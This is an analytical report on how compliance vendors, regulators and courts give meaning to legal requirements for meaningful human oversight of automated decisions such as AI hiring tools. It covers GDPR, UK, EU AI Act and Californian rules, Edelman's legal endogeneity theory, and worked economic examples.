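# How Compliance Vendors Shape What Counts as Human Oversight of AI

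## What the law asks of a human reviewer, and what it leaves open

Human oversight of AI means that people watch, check and, where necessary, overrule what an AI system produces. Several laws now require it, or attach consequences to its absence, when software helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. Most of these laws give little detail about what the person must do. Companies that sell AI tools, compliance software, audits and advice fill in the detail by turning a phrase such as "meaningful human involvement" into a screen, a questionnaire, an approval button and a file of evidence. Their customers want to satisfy a regulator, and a product can help them do that whether or not the reviewer catches any mistakes. Regulators may eventually treat these products as the normal way of obeying the law.

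A hiring manager might use a dashboard to work through 800 applications for a post, each scored from 0 to 100 by an AI tool. The manager sees a 34 next to one name and clicks "reject", and the candidate gets an email. Whether that click was a review depends on whether the manager opened the application, knew what the score measured, had time to think, and could have kept the candidate in without getting into trouble. The dashboard may not show these facts, and the main legal tests rely on different ones.

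### Article 22 of the GDPR

The oldest of these tests is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data that has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's own examples is online recruiting without human intervention. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three cases in which a company may take such decisions: a contract makes them necessary, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

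Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The easy cases involve no person at all, like the driver deactivations for which the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, as its French counterpart reported in *Automated decisions* (2026). Cases where a manager clicks to approve a decision are harder. On a literal reading, the click would be enough to escape Article 22, because a person took part.

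Data protection authorities rejected that reading early. In 2017 their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, issued guidelines requiring human involvement to be meaningful, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score without assessing it. The reviewer also needs the "authority and competence" to override the system, as the British consultancy DPO Centre puts it in *AI and Article 22*. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, told organisations that year to look for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its outputs, since their decisions might count as solely automated. Frequent agreement is not a failing in itself, because a good tool should usually be right, but reviewers need to be able to show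 that they assessed the outputs, so records of review had legal value from then on.

The EU's Court of Justice widened Article 22 in December 2023. In the SCHUFA case, about a German credit bureau, it held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The case did not concern recruitment, but if the court's reasoning applies to hiring, the hiring tool's score of 34 could be the decision, and the click that followed could be a formality.

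### The UK's Article 22A

The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Companies may now take significant decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

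Article 22A of the UK GDPR (in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*) defines a decision as "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The law doesn't define "meaningful", although Article 22D lets a minister decide by regulation which cases count.

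For now the fullest reading is the ICO's, in the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The ICO lists five criteria, and does not present them as exhaustive. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can still affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
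- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision. Occasional spot-checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the decisions left unchecked. The involvement has to come before the company applies the decision to the person, and having designed the system does not count. If the hiring tool automatically rejects everyone scoring below 20 and shows the manager only the rest, nobody has reviewed the candidates below 20. The ICO also wants a record of how the human took part.

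One example in the ICO's guidance is less demanding than the list. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, and the ICO counts this review as meaningful. The example leaves out how long the manager looked at the data, whether anyone asked the employee for an explanation, and whether this manager has ever declined to issue a warning. A software maker could reproduce the example by giving the manager a flag, a page of data and a button.

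The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed at the end of May 2026, and the ICO's list of technology guidance in development gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November. The final version will feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Clearer rules seem to be needed. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the regulator also found that many employers described hiring tools as decision support when often no real review took place.

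### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes at the subject from product safety. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, hiring tools among them, and divides them between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the software maker is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the whole of Article 14, which has five paragraphs:

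1. Providers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
3. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system, identifies them for the deployer to carry out, or does both.
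4. The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies; to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output; to interpret the output correctly; to disregard or reverse it; and to halt the system safely.
5. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The two-person rule can fall away in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

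Paragraph 4 of Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do. A dashboard with a clear explanation of the score, a warning about automation bias and an override button meets much of this requirement, even if nobody ever uses the button. Only paragraph 5 requires a specific check before a decision can go ahead, and it does not apply to hiring. Article 14 also sets no minimum time per case, maximum workload or share of errors that overseers must catch. Deployers must give overseers enough training, authority and support, as Andrews notes in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, but how much is enough remains open.

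### California's three-part definition

California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the duties on businesses begin on 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means deciding without human involvement. The National Law Review summarises the three requirements for human involvement. A human must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

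This is stricter than Article 14 in one respect, because it requires the reviewer to do the analysis, not only to be able to do it. A manager who looks only at the 34 would not meet it. Following it also takes up much of the labour the employer bought the tool to save, since reviewing 800 applications at five minutes each takes about 67 hours. Littler, an employment law firm, tells employers that adequate human involvement exempts a tool from the rules entirely, but concedes that such involvement may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few posts.

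### A way out of the rules, or a duty under them

Under the GDPR, the UK law and the Californian rules, the employer is exempt from the special rules on automated decisions if the manager's review is real, and the candidate loses the rights that come with those rules. An article in the National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception and presents it as a way to avoid burdensome compliance work. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a British police force can also skip the usual safeguards, for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if it reconsiders the automated decision soon afterwards with meaningful human involvement. That review replaces the affected person's own chance to object.

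The AI Act offers no such exit. A high-risk hiring tool needs human oversight, and providing it leaves every other duty in place.

A product that serves one purpose can therefore fail to serve the other. If an employer appoints someone to monitor the tool's overall behaviour, investigate odd patterns and switch it off if necessary, that person may be the kind of overseer Article 14 requires. But they don't review individual candidates, so each rejection is still solely automated under the ICO's draft criteria. A vendor can sell either this arrangement or case-by-case review as "human oversight".

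The two laws also give employers different financial incentives. Under data protection law, an employer gains if it can call the manager's click a review, even if the click never changes an outcome. Under the AI Act, it gains by meeting the oversight duty as cheaply as an inspector will accept. Neither gain depends directly on how many bad rejections the manager stops.

### Who gives the first reading

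Under Article 14(3), the provider identifies the oversight measures before the system goes on the market, including those the employer must carry out. The company selling a hiring tool therefore makes the first decision about what overseeing it involves, including which explanation appears beside the score, how many clicks it takes to reject a candidate, and what the manager should check. Andrews points out that if the system causes harm, it will matter how far the person in charge followed the provider's instructions. So those instructions can become the standard for judging the customer's conduct.

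The human oversight duties do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the harmonised standards were late. Companies that follow these European technical standards are presumed to meet the law. One on human oversight is still in draft, though companies are already buying products to meet that duty.

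Several kinds of vendor serve companies that use AI. Makers of AI tools supply the review step, the point in a workflow where a person must approve, change or reject an output. Makers of governance software sell systems that list a company's AI tools, map laws to tasks and store proof that the tasks were done. One of them, Modulos, advertises its place in a ranking of "AI Governance Platforms" by the research firm Gartner, which suggests that the category is established. Compliance automation firms connect to a customer's systems and collect evidence for audits. Consultancies write policies and train reviewers, while certifiers check a company against a standard and issue a certificate. Among these vendors, Article 14(3) gives only the maker of the AI tool a say in human oversight. The others have influence because customers ask them what the law means.

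*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), written for a firm that sells AI compliance training, proposes three tests: the reviewer can reach a different outcome and does so often enough to prove it, can see why the person was flagged, and has the time, training and standing to disagree. The ICO's draft does not require reviewers to disagree often enough to prove they can. Hennis also challenges much of the market by warning that a supplier's compliance pack is evidence about the tool and does not show whether a person looked at the output. The ICO took a similar view of online advertising in *AdTech 3.0*, where it found that organisations increasingly depended on suppliers for assurance and told them not to rely on labels or contractual promises alone.

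### What a company can prove

An employer defending the manager's click might show that an oversight measure exists, such as a named reviewer, a training certificate, or an override button. It might show that the measure was used, with a log of who opened the application, for how long, and what reason they gave. Or it might show that the review caught errors. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

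Langer and colleagues place a checklist at one end of this range and an experiment at the other. The checklist has items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Auditors would call each item a compliance control, a stated measure whose presence they can check. In the experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they spot and correct the faulty outputs. The checklist is cheap, but a company can pass it with oversight that does not work. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify it in hindsight as the best available.

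Usage logs can mislead, though they look like a good compromise. Suppose 40 of the tool's 800 outputs are wrong, and the manager changes 48 outputs, only 4 of them wrong. The override rate, the share of outputs the reviewer changes, is 6 per cent, which looks like independent judgment. But the error detection rate, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, is only 10 per cent. The manager has missed 36 errors and spoiled 44 correct results. This manager might well pass Hennis's test of disagreeing often enough, because it measures the override rate.

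The second figure is hard to measure. Langer and colleagues note that experiments need money and specialists, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the experiments after a software update or a change of staff. Some of the harms, especially unfairness, have no agreed definition to test against. In hiring, an employer also rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. A test would probably have to use obvious mistakes, such as a score that overlooks a required qualification. Software can provide proof that a measure exists as soon as it is installed, and proof that it is used each time someone clicks. But to find out whether the manager catches errors, someone has to put known errors in the queue and count how many get through.

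## Theory: how a seller's reading of a law becomes the accepted one

None of the laws on human involvement requires a company to run that test, so the company has to offer some other proof that its reviewers do their job, and a regulator or judge has to decide whether to accept it. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how such proofs gain acceptance under American laws against race and sex discrimination at work, which also set a goal and left employers to work out how to reach it. She called her theory legal endogeneity because the meaning of the law comes from inside the group it regulates. Companies develop their own ways of complying, and courts and regulators come to accept these as what the law requires.

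### From a vague law to a court's approval

Edelman published the full theory in her book *Working Law* (2016), and Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) retells it stage by stage. The process starts with a vague law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by employers but does not define it. The courts then gave employers credit for having procedures. In *Meritor* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a grievance procedure did not in itself protect an employer from a sexual harassment claim, but suggested that a better procedure might have helped. In *Faragher* (1998), it turned that suggestion into a formal defence for employers who could show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

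Few managers read statutes or rulings, so they learn about the law from personnel specialists, in-house lawyers and consultants, whose job is to protect the employer. These professionals therefore tend to present discrimination law as a risk of being sued, which is a narrower problem than discrimination itself. Outside advisers also have services to sell, which look more important when the law sounds frightening.

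The professionals then set up visible structures, such as an equal opportunity policy, a diversity office or a complaints procedure. Some of these change how a company behaves. Others are symbolic compliance, meaning they show attention to a law without necessarily achieving its purpose. A company can write a policy and never enforce it, appoint a diversity officer with no power, or hold hearings at which every complaint fails.

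Professionals meet at conferences and copy one another's structures, both good and bad. Eventually a company without a policy looks careless, whether or not such policies reduce discrimination. The structures also change how complaints are handled. An employee goes first to the company's officers, who apply the company's rules. If she skips that stage, the company's lawyers can use the omission against her. Some employees give up, and when a case does reach court, much of the argument is about the procedure rather than the discrimination.

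Judges are the last to accept the seller's reading of the law. At first they only mention a company's structures in their rulings. Later they treat the structures as relevant to whether discrimination took place. Eventually some judges accept the mere presence of a structure as sufficient evidence that there was no discrimination, which Edelman called deference. Each such ruling gives consultants another reason to recommend the same structure to the next client.

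### What American court rulings show

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) tested the last stage in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*. They analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, taking about every fiftieth case from a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure, from anti-harassment policies to redundancy plans. They counted deference only if a judge used a structure as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. A case did not count as deference if the judge examined the structure even superficially, so the figures are a minimum.

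One ruling they describe, *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), shows how far deference could go. An employee accused her supervisor of harassment, and the employer pointed to its complaints procedure. That procedure required her to complain first to the supervisor she was accusing, and it did not promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem but still found for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

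In the trial courts, deference appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from nothing before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. The odds that an employee would win anything were about two-thirds lower for each structure the judge deferred to without examining it, after allowing for the type of claim, the court, the year and other factors. The reduction was only slightly larger when the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate. Employers therefore have little legal reason to pay for better structures.

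It is unclear from the opinions whether deference led judges to their decisions or helped them justify decisions they had already made. Krieger and colleagues think much of the deference is an unconscious shortcut. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in rulings made before trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. These findings make deliberate bias less likely, but the pattern may have another explanation. Judges mostly rule on the points the parties raise, and an employee with a weak case may also have had a lawyer who never challenged the procedure. Whatever the cause, an employer reading these opinions would learn that employers with a procedure win more often.

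*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), an earlier analysis of the same body of opinions, found that judges deferred most readily in cases that depended on the employer's intent. Nobody can observe intent, so judges looked for outward signs that the employer was rational and fair. Someone inspecting human oversight of AI faces a similar problem. It is hard to establish whether a manager thought about an application, while the training certificate and the log are already on file. But a regulator, unlike a judge in a discrimination case, can test the manager with applications that contain known errors.

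Some structures did work. Research cited by Krieger and colleagues found that employers appointed more women and minority managers when they were accountable for meeting targets and timetables, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. So the useful structures were the ones tied to a result an outsider could measure.

### The same process in privacy law

Waldman, a law professor, argues that privacy law is going through the same process. He interviewed privacy professionals, lawyers, engineers and software sellers, attended their conferences and watched product demonstrations. Privacy law presents similar conditions. The GDPR requires privacy "by design" without explaining what a designer must do, and requires impact assessments and records of processing, which a company can produce on paper. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer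 protection agency, demands "adequate" notice of how a company uses data but has never defined the word.

The people Waldman interviewed knew that the GDPR concerns risks to individuals. But one company lawyer said that many of the programmes he had seen dealt more with risks to the organisation, such as fines and lawsuits. Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". In a later interview with the law professor Daniel Solove, Waldman described two companies that had reduced the impact assessment to a small chart on engineers' desks. One of them told its engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box.

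His strongest evidence that a regulator accepts such material comes from the FTC's settlements. One required Google to submit regular assessments by an independent outsider. In the first report, the assessor concluded, in language close to the FTC order's, that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. Facebook was under a similar order, and the US government alleged in a 2019 complaint that the company had misled the FTC during its assessments. According to Waldman, the settlement that followed still let assessors rely entirely on documents Facebook gave them.

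Other parts of Waldman's case are weaker. He counts it as deference that an FTC complaint against a toy seller mentioned the company's privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification firm. On Edelman's scale, a mention is only the first step, and the FTC later sued TRUSTe for failing to recheck the companies it had certified. Waldman himself describes the process in privacy law as incomplete. His interviews show how professionals think and what they produce, but he did not measure whether companies with more paperwork treat personal data worse. His later article, *Outsourcing Privacy*, examines the role of software sellers.

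### Legal judgments inside software

*Technologies of Compliance* (2010), by the Berkeley law professor Kenneth Bamberger, examines what happens when a company puts its reading of the law into software. It deals with the systems that banks use to manage risk. Financial regulators had often chosen broad principles over detailed rules so that firms would use their judgment. But a programmer cannot code a broad principle and has to replace it with an exact rule. The managers who rely on the program may not know this has happened, whereas employees in Edelman's cases could at least read the policies.

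Legislators and regulators usually publish their proposals and invite comment, while software companies make their choices in private. Bamberger objected to leaving the interpretation of law to "private third-parties invisible to regulators". He wanted more openness, more technical expertise among regulators, and systems that left room for human judgment.

The hiring tool shows how this could happen with human oversight. The authority to alter a decision, one of the ICO's criteria, becomes a permission setting that turns on the override button. Taking the relevant facts into account becomes a page showing six facts the designer chose. If the page leaves out a career break that explains a low score, a rejected candidate has no written rule to quote and probably does not know the page exists. The employer may not know what was left out either. The policies Edelman studied spread from one company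 to the next by imitation, but a software update can give thousands of customers the same reading of the law at once.

That uniformity could also help a regulator. Fixing one default setting would correct the practice of every customer who uses it, faster than any inspector could change thousands of separate office routines. But the regulator would first have to obtain the settings and employ people who understand them.

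### The case for open-ended law and shared tools

Bamberger also co-wrote the best-known study on the other side, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), with Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley colleague. They conducted more than 100 interviews with chief privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, engineers in the same companies, and regulators. They found that companies in the United States and Germany, where regulation was more ambiguous, managed privacy best, while those in rule-bound France and Spain tended towards box-ticking. If vague law led mainly to empty paperwork, the American and German companies should have done worst.

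In Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation, a junior employee can fill in the forms if the regulator settles every detail. But if the law is open-ended, the company needs a senior person with outside contacts to work out what regulators, campaigners and customers will expect. They told Solove that such "boundary-spanning" officers had access to the board and placed privacy staff inside the teams that designed products. In France, where regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, the equivalent officers were more junior and had little say in how to interpret it.

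Bamberger and Mulligan illustrate this with Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who then went to prison. Some years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. They say the law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more resources and power and had set up a human rights programme. On Edelman's account, such a programme could easily have been for show, but this one seems to have changed what Yahoo did. One company is weak evidence, though, and the public outrage over Shi Tao may have changed Yahoo's behaviour by itself.

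The meaning of a vague law can also be worked out in public. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, an earlier article by Bamberger and Mulligan, described how the FTC, campaigners, the press and privacy professionals together moved American practice away from relying largely on notices and consent forms and towards asking whether a company had violated consumers' reasonable expectations. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar whose work Waldman discusses, argues that the GDPR's loose terms become clear when read with regulators' guidance, and that the system is meant to work this way. The ICO's five criteria for meaningful involvement fit her description. Waldman concedes that even a focus on company risk can be useful, because the threat of a fine of 4 per cent of global revenue makes companies listen to their privacy officers.

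Shared tools could extend these benefits to companies that have no such officer. A firm with 30 employees and one hiring tool will not appoint a head of AI oversight. A decent template would at least prompt it to ask who can overrule the score, whether that person understands it, and what happens to candidates the software filters out. *Compliance Personnel*, an essay on automated compliance in finance, notes a drawback: firms without their rivals' resources still have to depend on the systems they can afford. A small firm may need the template because it has no expert, but without an expert it cannot judge whether the template is any good.

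Bamberger and Mulligan's findings are more limited. Bamberger and Mulligan credit capable people inside companies, but a company might buy software to avoid needing such people. Their American interviewees were officers whom peers had named as leaders, so their companies would be among the least likely to show empty compliance. The interviews describe how companies manage privacy and do not measure how well customers fare. With only five countries, something other than the style of regulation could explain the differences.

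Waldman gave a fuller reply in *Industry Unbound* (2021), after nearly four years of fieldwork. He accepts that many privacy professionals care about privacy, but argues that the company decides what they work on. One team he followed had broad ideas about privacy, yet almost everything it produced concerned consent buttons and readable policies. He told Solove that he would judge a privacy programme by its results rather than its processes. Solove disagrees with him about the programmes and thinks many do some good.

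### What each account predicts

Edelman and *Privacy on the Ground* disagree less about vague law than they appear to. Edelman attributed the trouble in her cases to a vague goal combined with legal credit for procedures, which gave employers something easier to aim for than the goal itself. The French and Spanish companies in *Privacy on the Ground* seem to have treated compliance as a checklist because their regulators had given them one. Both accounts suggest that a company will do what earns it credit. Article 14 of the AI Act has the combination that worried Edelman, because it sets a vague goal and lists capabilities.

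The two sides disagree about what happens next, and different kinds of evidence can test them.

| Evidence | If legal endogeneity is at work | If open-ended law strengthens professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Product documents | Sellers turn judgment into items that a customer can tick and store, and rival products settle on the same items | Products prompt customers to check whether reviewers have the time, information and power to change a decision |
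| Inspections and court rulings | Officials accept a policy, log or named reviewer as proof, and do so more often as these become common | Officials look behind the records, and open wording helps them to do so |
| Experiments on reviewers | Extra records and approval steps leave the error detection rate about where it was | Training, authority and well-designed records raise the error detection rate |
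| Small companies | Tools take the place of people who might have questioned the AI | Companies with tools catch more errors than similar companies without them |
| Older compliance markets | Customers keep buying products that fail to achieve the law's purpose | Professionals and regulators drive such products out |

Extensive documentation would not show which account is right, because both predict it. An example of a useless policy or a dedicated officer would not settle it either, since both sides accept that these exist. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law (2019)*, a review of Edelman's book, leaves to future research the question of what conditions might make symbolic structures effective.

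### Paying for what can be measured

Edelman's theory explains why officials might accept weak proof. Economics helps explain why a company would stop at weak proof when it could afford real review. The standard model comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which describes a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Teachers are the usual example. A school can measure test scores but not curiosity, so if it pays teachers for test scores, they will spend more time on the test and less on everything else. Waldman likewise compares risk-based privacy programmes to "teaching to the test".

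A simplified version has two tasks, paperwork and careful review, and the employer can pay a bonus only for paperwork. Let P be the value to the employer of one more unit of paperwork, and R the value of one more unit of review. Let k be the amount of review that the worker gives up for each extra unit of paperwork. If we ignore the part that luck plays in the measurements, the best bonus per unit of paperwork is

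bonus = P − k × R

Suppose a unit of paperwork is worth £10, a unit of review is worth £50, and each unit of paperwork displaces 0.3 units of review. The formula gives £10 − £15 = −£5, so the employer should pay no bonus for paperwork. Although the paperwork has some value, the bonus would destroy more value than it produced. A flat salary would be better, provided the worker is willing to do some careful review without a bonus.

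In regulation, the regulator is the employer, the company is the worker, and the bonus is a smaller chance of a fine. Paperwork can take time away from careful review. A manager who spends 30 seconds typing a reason for each of 800 decisions loses almost seven hours that could have gone into reading applications. But typing a reason might make the manager think. In that case paperwork increases careful review, k is negative, and the regulator should reward paperwork more than its own value would justify. Much of the argument about compliance tools therefore depends on whether k is positive or negative, which only evidence about reviewers can settle.

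### A worked example

A company can neglect human review even if paperwork takes nothing away from it. In an example with invented figures, a company uses AI to make decisions about people and faces a £2 million fine if it fails an inspection. It has a 5 per cent chance of being inspected in any year. Inspectors read its paperwork but do not test its reviewers.

Complete paperwork costs £30,000 a year and raises the company's chance of passing an inspection from 20% to 90%. The expected saving is £2 million × 5% × 70%, or £70,000, so the paperwork leaves the company £40,000 better off.

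Real review costs the company £90,000 a year and prevents 300 wrong decisions, each of which would cost its victim £5,000, or £1.5 million in total. But only 2 per cent of victims ever obtain compensation, so the company saves just £30,000 in payments to six people. Real review would leave it £60,000 worse off, so it buys only the paperwork.

Now suppose that inspectors ignore the paperwork and test how many errors the reviewers catch, and that real review raises the chance of passing from 20 to 90 per cent. Real review now saves £70,000 in expected fines as well as £30,000 in compensation. The total saving of £100,000 is more than the review costs, so the company buys it. The table shows the company's total expected cost per year, which includes the price of what it buys, expected fines and compensation.

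| What the company buys | Inspectors read paperwork | Inspectors test error detection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | £110,000 | £110,000 |
| Paperwork only | £70,000 | £140,000 |
| Real review only | £170,000 | £100,000 |
| Both | £130,000 | £130,000 |

The company's best option costs £70,000 if inspectors read paperwork and £100,000 if they test for errors. So the company has a reason to prefer paperwork inspections, and the seller of the paperwork has a stronger reason.

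The most important assumption is that victims rarely receive compensation. If more than 6 per cent of them did, real review would pay for itself whatever the inspectors looked at. The size of the fine matters much less than one might expect. Doubling it would raise the value of the paperwork to £140,000 but add nothing to the value of review as long as inspectors read only paperwork.

Changing the inspections may not solve the problem either, because real review leaves the company only £10,000 better off. The company would stop buying real review if the yearly chance of inspection fell below about 4.3 per cent, or if the test wrongly failed companies with real review more than a fifth of the time. The example also leaves out the cost of the tests to the regulator.

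The example also assumes that the company gains nothing from better decisions. If each prevented error were worth more than £200 to the company, real review would be profitable even without inspections. A lender that turns away good customers, or an employer that rejects its best applicants, could easily lose more than that per error. The example further assumes that paperwork prevents no errors. If it led reviewers to catch 30 of the 300, it would save the victims £150,000, five times what it costs. Bamberger and Mulligan's account gives some reason to expect both kinds of gain, at least in companies where a capable person is in charge.

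### When the buyer cannot judge the product

A company that does lose money through wrong decisions may still fail to buy good oversight, because it may not recognise it. Economists call products like this, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them, credence goods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, for example, the owner still does not know whether it needed the part. Buyers may therefore never find out that a seller was dishonest or careless.

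A review step in hiring software fits this description, because the employer seldom finds out which rejections were mistakes. Even the promise that a product will satisfy an inspector is hard to check, because inspections may be rare. If each company had a 5 per cent chance of inspection every year, about 60 per cent would go ten years without one.

Sellers in such a market compete on what customers can see, such as price, speed of installation or the number of laws covered. A seller whose review step catches more errors has trouble proving it, and so has trouble charging for it. Published results from tests with known errors would help employers that want good oversight but cannot recognise it. They would have little effect on a company like the one in the worked example, which knows what it is buying and has no financial reason to want more. Giving that company a reason would take a different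 kind of inspection, or more victims obtaining compensation.

The rejected candidate is worse off than either kind of buyer because they neither chose the product nor saw the review. Buyers of other credence goods often rely on an independent expert, and a certifier could test review steps for everyone. But if the seller or the employer chooses and pays the certifier, the certifier has a reason to be lenient. Researchers tried to address this problem in a trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

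## Product documents: what governance software, templates and consultants ask for

If Edelman's theory holds for human oversight, vendors should be turning judgment into items that customers can tick off and store, and rival products should be converging on the same items. Vendors' help pages, white papers and sales pages are a good place to check because they show what a company sells and how it explains the law to customers, though they don't show how customers use the product. An employer with a minimal checklist might still review every application carefully, while one with a demanding checklist might tick the boxes without reading them.

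### From legal clause to dashboard

Most of the products take the customer through the same five steps. The power to override an AI's output, in Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act, is a simple example. In this example, each step after the first comes from a different vendor.

1. The law requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard, override or reverse its output.
2. A vendor rewrites the clause as a compliance control. Stolk, Kleinloog and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance & Control Framework*, set out 32 of these for the software company Deeploy and partners such as the testing firm Nemko. One is that the people responsible for oversight can intervene in the system or override its results.
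3. The control becomes a task. Microsoft, in *Build and manage assessments in Compliance Manager*, calls such tasks "improvement actions". Some are technical, such as switching on a setting, and others are organisational, such as adopting a workplace policy.
4. Someone supplies evidence. Modulos, in *AI governance that runs on a schedule*, shows a sample record in which an engineer attaches a test report to a control as a PDF. Three days later the control's owner changes its status to "executed".
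5. The software displays the result. Ardoq, which makes software for mapping a company's IT systems, stores a pass or fail with a written rationale and the name of the approver, and feeds a dashboard, as Gibson explains in *How to Use Ardoq to Track Compliance with the EU AI Act*.

The clause concerns a person who can change a result, but the dashboard shows only a pass, so someone reading it cannot tell whether the hiring manager knows how to override a score or would get into trouble for doing so often.

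Microsoft's rules for the last step are the most exact. Its Purview Compliance Manager has templates for more than 360 regulations. Four cover AI: one for the AI Act, two for international standards and one for a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A control shows as "passed" if all its improvement actions have passed, or if at least one has passed and the rest are out of scope. A control with five actions could therefore pass with only one passed action if the other four are out of scope. Completed actions also earn points towards a compliance score.

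This method suits IT security, where much depends on settings. If two-factor authentication is on, it applies to every login, and software can check it as often as the customer likes. Vanta, a compliance automation firm, advertises more than 1,200 automated control tests that run every hour. But checking that an override button is enabled doesn't show whether anyone uses it. Vanta concedes part of this point in *How ISO 42001 helps with EU AI Act compliance*, where it says that AI frameworks depend more on processes and governance than on technical configuration.

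A company can also do much of the documentation without involving the reviewers. Microsoft's *Establish AI Compliance Documentation*, a guide for administrators, lists human oversight among the requirements that the templates turn into actions a company can "assign, track, and evidence". It rates the effect on users as low because end users "are not affected". That rating covers setting up the records, and a particular action might still change what the hiring manager sees. But administrators and compliance staff do this work, and they may never have reviewed an application.

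Credo AI is the most open about translating rules into tasks. It sells "policy packs" that it says turn laws and guidelines into "checklists of actionable steps". It released its first pack for the AI Act in 2023, before the EU had settled the text. That pack gave each of a customer's AI uses a "readiness score" and listed the requirements still to meet. Some companies could therefore have had a score for human oversight before the law was final.

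### One signature or 800

Human approval can mean quite different things in different products. Gibson's guide for Ardoq recommends adopting a "Human-in-the-Loop" principle and then relying on the "Approved By" field, which records that a person has signed off the AI system's compliance status. A hiring tool that scores 800 candidates would need one signature for the whole tool, and nobody would have to sign off the individual rejections. The signature makes a named person answerable for the tool, but under the ICO's draft criteria it would not count as meaningful human involvement in any of the rejections, because the reviewer has to assess every decision.

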